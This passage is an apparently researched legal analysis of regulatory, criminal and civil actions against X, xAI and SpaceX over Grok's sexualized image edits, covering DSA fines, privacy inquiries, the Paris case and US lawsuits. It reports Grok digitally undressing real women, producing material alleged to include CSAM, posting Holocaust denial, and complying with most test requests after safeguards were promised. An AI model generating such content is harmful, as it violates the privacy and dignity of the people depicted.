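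In its Meta findings, the Commission objected that Meta had not sufficiently assessed specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated advertisements impersonating public figures. Identifying scams as a risk was not enough. If the Commission holds X to that standard, a few general sentences about generative AI are unlikely to satisfy it. Nudification was also a known danger. MediaLaws called non-consensual pornographic imagery a well-documented and widely discussed risk of generative AI.

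X's first public response in January put the responsibility on users. Yaşar quotes its warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The warning is a poor answer under Article 34, which explicitly covers risks arising from how people use a service, though it may be fair to the users.

### The €120 million decision

The Commission's earlier fine is useful mainly as a guide to procedure, because it concerned transparency failings and not whether X had assessed Grok properly. The Commission fined X €45 million for blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts it had verified, €35 million for an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and €40 million for obstacles to researchers seeking public data.

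*Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) shows whom the Commission will pursue. It treats four parties together as the provider of X: XIUC, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Elon Musk personally. They are jointly liable, so the Commission can demand the whole sum from any of them.

X objected to this approach, arguing that the Commission had addressed its 2023 designation only to XIUC, under that company's former name, and that a "provider" is the company that actually runs the service. It also argued that the Commission had shown no specific link between Musk's other businesses and the alleged breaches. The Commission replied that the DSA regulates a service regardless of its corporate structure, and borrowed the principle from competition law that companies under one controlling owner can form a single economic unit. It cited Musk's own posts announcing changes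 to the checkmarks and to data access as evidence that he controlled X.

The Commission already counts the parent of the company that makes Grok as part of X's provider. SpaceX has since bought that parent, so a decision on Grok could name SpaceX too. Britain's regulator, by contrast, can investigate XIUC over images on X but has difficulty investigating the company that makes the chatbot.

X had to propose remedies after the Commission's decision to fine it in late 2025, and the Commission accepted them on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) and MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). While cooperating on remedies, X was also contesting the fine. It has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and on 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied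 to support that challenge.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The American support adds political pressure, but the judges still have to decide the case under EU law. If X repeats its objections to the definition of "provider" and wins on that point, the Commission would have to reconsider whom it can hold responsible for Grok and how large a fine it can impose.

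### How large a fine could be

The Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the financial year before the decision. The parties disagree about whose turnover to use.

X argued that only XIUC's turnover should count. The Commission used the turnover of everything in the economic unit that Musk ultimately controls. It redacted X Holdings' turnover from the public text but said that the three fines together did not exceed 6% of it. The fines totalled €120 million, so X Holdings must have had a turnover of at least €2 billion in 2024.

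For a decision on Grok, the narrower option would be to count only SpaceX's AI business, which includes X. The wider option would be to count the whole group, with its rockets and satellites. Suppose, purely to show the difference, that the AI business had a turnover of $3 billion and the group $15 billion:

| Turnover counted | Calculation | Ceiling for one infringement |
|---|---|---|
| AI business only | 6% of $3 billion | $180 million |
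| Whole group | 6% of $15 billion | $900 million |

The Commission's reasoning in 2025 suggests that it would count the whole group's revenue. Its preliminary findings of 2024 had already listed SpaceX among the companies Musk controlled, along with Neuralink and The Boring Company. SpaceX's purchase of xAI strengthens the argument, because SpaceX now owns X as well as sharing a controlling shareholder with it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also restates the company's past accounts to include xAI and X, so its 2025 revenue covers both even though it bought them in 2026. If the Commission decides the case in 2027, it will have to use revenue for 2026.

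The 6% ceiling applies to each infringement separately. The Commission suspects X of breaching Articles 34, 35 and 42. If it fined X for each breach, as it did for the three breaches in 2025, the theoretical maximum would be 18% of turnover.

These are upper limits, and any fine could be lower. In 2025 the Commission described its fines as a relatively small proportion of the turnover it could have counted, but it had reduced them because the DSA was new and this was the first decision of its kind. X could not expect that reduction again. If X failed to comply with a decision, the Commission could add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

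### The ban on nudification tools

An EU ban on AI nudification tools began to apply under the AI Act in the first week of December 2026. The ban applies to the AI product, while the DSA's duties fall on the platform, so the ban may matter most for standalone Grok, which the DSA barely covers.

The ban's obvious target is an app sold for undressing people in photographs. Grok is a harder case because it is a general-purpose chatbot that people can also use for nudification when its safeguards fail. If the ban covers only tools made for the purpose, Grok will probably fall outside it, as it seems likely to fall outside Britain's new offence for models "optimised" to make CSAM. If the ban also covers tools that lack adequate safeguards, tests like the one Reuters ran would be important evidence. Either way, a ban that took effect in December cannot settle whether X broke the law in January.

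Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is the best approach when the EU has not vigorously enforced its existing ones. MediaLaws likewise identified "ample legal bases for action" and described enforcement as the main difficulty. They have a good argument about pictures that Grok posted publicly on X, because the DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risk, and a new ban would not have made the Commission work any faster.

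The argument is weaker for private use. In January, heise online found no direct way for the Commission to act against an AI system as such. MediaLaws itself noted that the EU's directive on violence against women criminalizes some sexually explicit deepfakes but not every kind of manipulated intimate image. If a colleague uses the Grok app to digitally undress a woman and never posts the result, even vigorous enforcement of the DSA gives her little help. A ban that covered general-purpose chatbots could help her if it were enforced.

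## Privacy regulators, prosecutors, national blocks and the United States

Privacy law may protect a woman more than platform law does when a colleague privately uses Grok to undress her in a photograph, because privacy law governs what a company does with the photograph whether or not anyone publishes the result. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) opened inquiries in February 2026. French prosecutors are using criminal law, which can apply to executives as well as companies, and American states have relied largely on consumer protection law.

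| Authority | Law | Target | Opened | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | XIUC | 16 February 2026 | Inquiry opened; no known decision |
| ICO, UK | UK GDPR, Data Protection Act 2018 | XIUC and X.AI LLC | 3 February 2026 | Investigations opened; no known decision |
| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | X and xAI companies, Musk, Linda Yaccarino | Images added to an existing case on 2 January 2026 | Investigating judges took over in May |
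| California attorney general | State law | xAI | 14 January 2026 | Letter demanding that xAI stop, 16 January |
| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | Consumer protection | SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and others | 23 November 2026 | Lawsuits filed |

### Why making the picture can breach privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU define personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A recognizable photograph of the woman qualifies. Both laws also define "processing" broadly, to include collecting, storing and disseminating data, as well as "adaptation or alteration", which fairly describes editing a photograph.

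When someone tags @Grok under a picture, the software collects the picture, alters it and publishes the result. The standalone app does the same except that it doesn't publish the result. A company needs a legal ground for each step, and it is hard to think of one for digitally undressing someone without her consent. The body in the edited picture is invented, but the picture still relates to her if her face identifies her.

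The GDPR may not apply to the colleague, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. That exemption does not cover a company that provides the means for such activity.

The Irish regulator is examining whether XIUC complied with four articles of the GDPR. Article 5 sets out basic principles such as fairness, and Article 6 requires a legal ground for processing personal data. Article 25 requires a company to build safeguards into a product from the design stage. Article 35 requires a written assessment before a company starts processing likely to put people at high risk. Ofcom and the European Commission are also asking what XIUC assessed before launching Grok's functions, so a missing assessment could count against it under three laws.

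The maximum fine for breaching Articles 5 or 6 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Articles 25 and 35 it is half that. The Irish inquiry covers both the creation and publication of images, but only through Grok functions "within the X platform", so standalone Grok seems to fall outside it.

The ICO is investigating X.AI LLC as well as XIUC, and its investigations cover both the development and the deployment of Grok. They could therefore cover pictures that standalone Grok makes for a single user, which the Online Safety Act generally leaves outside Ofcom's remit. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also issue enforcement notices, and one that required changes to how Grok handles photographs of real people might matter more than a fine. In February the ICO said it had not yet reached a view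 on whether there was enough evidence of a breach.

The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, called the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path", since the legal questions are not new. That seems right, although the heaviest duties fall on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data, and xAI could argue that the user decides this by choosing the photograph and writing the instruction. But xAI decided which requests Grok would fulfil, and it would struggle to argue that effective safeguards were unavailable, because three rival chatbots declined every such request in Reuters' tests.

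Musk first responded to the scandal by saying that critics wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe*. Whatever its merits against Ofcom, this complaint fits the privacy cases badly, because they concern whether the companies could lawfully use a woman's photograph in this way, not the suppression of any opinion she had expressed.

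### The criminal case in Paris

Prosecutors in Paris were already investigating X when the image edits began. On 2 January 2026, two members of the French parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, contacted them about thousands of sexually explicit deepfakes that Grok had made and published. The prosecutors added the matter to their case the same day, ten days before Ofcom opened its own investigation. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

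The French case covers much more than images, which Ofcom and the Commission have concentrated on. French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the suspected offences included boosting engagement for far-right content, and that the investigation also concerned posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, so prosecutors can pursue Grok's written output directly.

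X denied wrongdoing and called the investigation politically motivated. Musk described the search as a political attack. Prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April, and he did not appear.

On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges would take charge. It asked them to place X.AI Holdings Corp., X Corp., xAI, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The judges can summon them for that purpose and, if they do not appear, issue a warrant that has the same legal effect, so Musk cannot stop the case by ignoring it. Formal investigation is far from a conviction, and the judges can drop the case instead of sending it to trial.

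Prosecutors have also raised the suspicion that someone deliberately encouraged the deepfake controversy to increase the value of X and xAI before the stock market listing. The known facts are consistent with that theory but are weak evidence for it. Musk shared his bikini picture on the day the surge began, and the number of people using Grok's AI features rose over the following three months. But he might have posted the picture as a joke, and the increase could have come from ordinary growth. Prosecutors would need evidence of intent, such as internal messages.

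A €60,000 fine would be negligible for SpaceX, and even the higher maximum that French law sets for companies would be far below what the Commission could impose. The criminal case matters mainly because police can seize evidence and because Musk and Yaccarino face it personally.

### Countries that blocked Grok

Turkey acted first. In July 2025, the same week as the "MechaHitler" posts, an Ankara court ordered some of Grok's content blocked after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey but ordinary political speech in most democracies. The order shows that a government can apply any of its speech laws to a chatbot, but it is poor evidence that Grok's output was harmful.

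Indonesia and Malaysia had stronger grounds when they temporarily blocked Grok over sexualized images on 10 and 11 January 2026. The Philippines followed within days. The blocks applied to Grok's own service and X stayed available, which did not suit the problem well, since the pictures that had spread most widely were the ones the @Grok account had posted on X.

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X introduced further safeguards. Indonesia lifted its own on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its written promises to prevent misuse.

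Grok was probably still unsafe when Malaysia lifted its block. Days later, it complied with most of the requests in Reuters' second round of tests, although it may have behaved differently in Malaysia than it did for reporters in the United States and Britain. A government that lifts a block based on a company's promises needs some way to check them, as a few reporters did in two days using photographs of themselves.

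### American states and the Take It Down Act

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop making and distributing non-consensual sexual images and CSAM. Such a letter is a warning of legal action, and only a court can compel a company to comply.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. The defendants include SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the renamed xAI, as Rankin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*. Virginia argues that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to promote a lagging product, and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. Its complaint cites Grok's published standing instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such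 as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.

Virginia also alleges that X misled the public in January about its new restrictions, because users could still make the images in the standalone app and on the website. X could answer that its promise covered only the @Grok account, and the court would then have to decide what an ordinary consumer would have understood. Virginia has a stronger argument about the limit on free users, which, according to the complaint, did not end the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable".

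The state wants $2,500 for each willful violation, an injunction, and the return of any profits from the conduct. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $250 million for 100,000 violations, but trivial if the court counted only a handful of misleading statements. Both suits rely heavily on investigative journalism, so the states may need the companies' internal records to prove what executives knew.

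SpaceXSI blames users and has acted on that view. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported that xAI sued a user in July over CSAM made with Grok while facing a suit over the same problem itself. Users who make such images deserve blame, but their guilt doesn't show that the company's safeguards were adequate.

Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people generate non-consensual sexualized images, and companies can be fined $500,000 for each violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Unlike the British and European platform laws, Minnesota's law applies even if nobody publishes the image.

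xAI sued to stop the law in late July. The judge's first response, as Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) paraphrased it, was to ask why the company had waited three months if the matter was so urgent. On 4 September the judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the law, even though the US Justice Department had supported Musk's side, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Techdirt, no friend of Musk or of nudification apps, thought the law too broadly drafted. A company can fairly object to a broad law while condemning the images, but the ruling leaves xAI having to comply.

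Federal law is narrower. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. X has to comply because it hosts users' posts. The removal duty was not yet in force during the surge, which came four months earlier, and it does not stop Grok from generating images. The Act's definition also broadly requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of the bikini and underwear edits that CCDH counted.

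### Does Section 230 protect what Grok makes?

American platforms have a defence that British and European platforms don't have in the same form. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a man makes a fake nude of his colleague with other software and uploads it to X, Section 230 blocks most civil claims against X, but it doesn't protect X from federal criminal charges. It also doesn't protect a service from claims over information the service created itself.

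If @Grok makes the picture, a court must decide who provided it. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. xAI could argue that Grok was only the man's tool, like a word processor used to write a libel. His colleague could answer that Grok generated the naked body from a clothed photograph and a few words the man supplied.

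The colleague has the better argument. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Here the unlawful part is the undressed body, which Grok drew. The wording "in whole or in part" also means that xAI can be responsible even if the man is too. The argument is still open to dispute, because courts developed the test for websites that arranged other people's words, and a judge could give more weight to the user's explicit request.

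SpaceX told investors that it relies on Section 230 for activities "including linking, caching, ranking, recommending and hosting". The examples don't include generating pictures, though the list may not be complete. They describe what X does with other people's posts much better than what Grok does with a photograph.

It would also help XIUC to argue in Britain that an @Grok reply is the company's own content, and in the United States that the same reply belongs to the user. The two laws use different definitions, so these positions aren't strictly contradictory, but opposing lawyers in each country would surely quote the argument the company made in the other.

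In the main private lawsuit, a group of women are suing xAI in a California federal court over deepfakes that show them in sexual situations, and they want to represent others in a class action. The judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the company also failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas. The known rulings are procedural victories that do not settle whether xAI is liable, though the first is substantial for women who might otherwise have had to drop their claims.

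The state lawsuits may partly avoid the question of Section 230 immunity. Virginia accuses X of misdescribing its safeguards, and Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements. X could more easily use Section 230 as a defence against Virginia's complaints about Grok's design.

### What SpaceX has told investors

SpaceX warned before its stock market listing that the investigations into Grok's images could lead to lawsuits, liability, government action and loss of access to certain markets. It gave the Irish inquiry as an example, according to AllMind's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery*. SpaceX also named Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, as a source of regulatory and reputational risk.

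The company had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses as of December 2025, partly for complaints about sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The figure in its August 2026 quarterly report was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

Neither sum is an estimate of what Grok will cost. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, listed patent, privacy and content-moderation disputes alongside the deepfake cases. The $176 million fall does not show that the risk from Grok has decreased, because a provision shrinks when a company pays a claim as well as when it lowers its estimate.

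The provisions also leave out much of the risk. SpaceX records a loss only when it is "probable and reasonably estimable", and an investigation without preliminary findings will often fail that test. The Ofcom, Commission and privacy cases could therefore end in large fines for which SpaceX had set aside little or nothing. SpaceX could afford them, as its *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, about 145 times the August provision.

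Losing a market could hurt more than a fine, and a dispute over X has already affected SpaceX. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations of the law by X. At the time, SpaceX and X were connected only through Musk. Now that SpaceX owns both X and the maker of Grok, a court or government in a similar dispute would find it easier to justify acting against Starlink.
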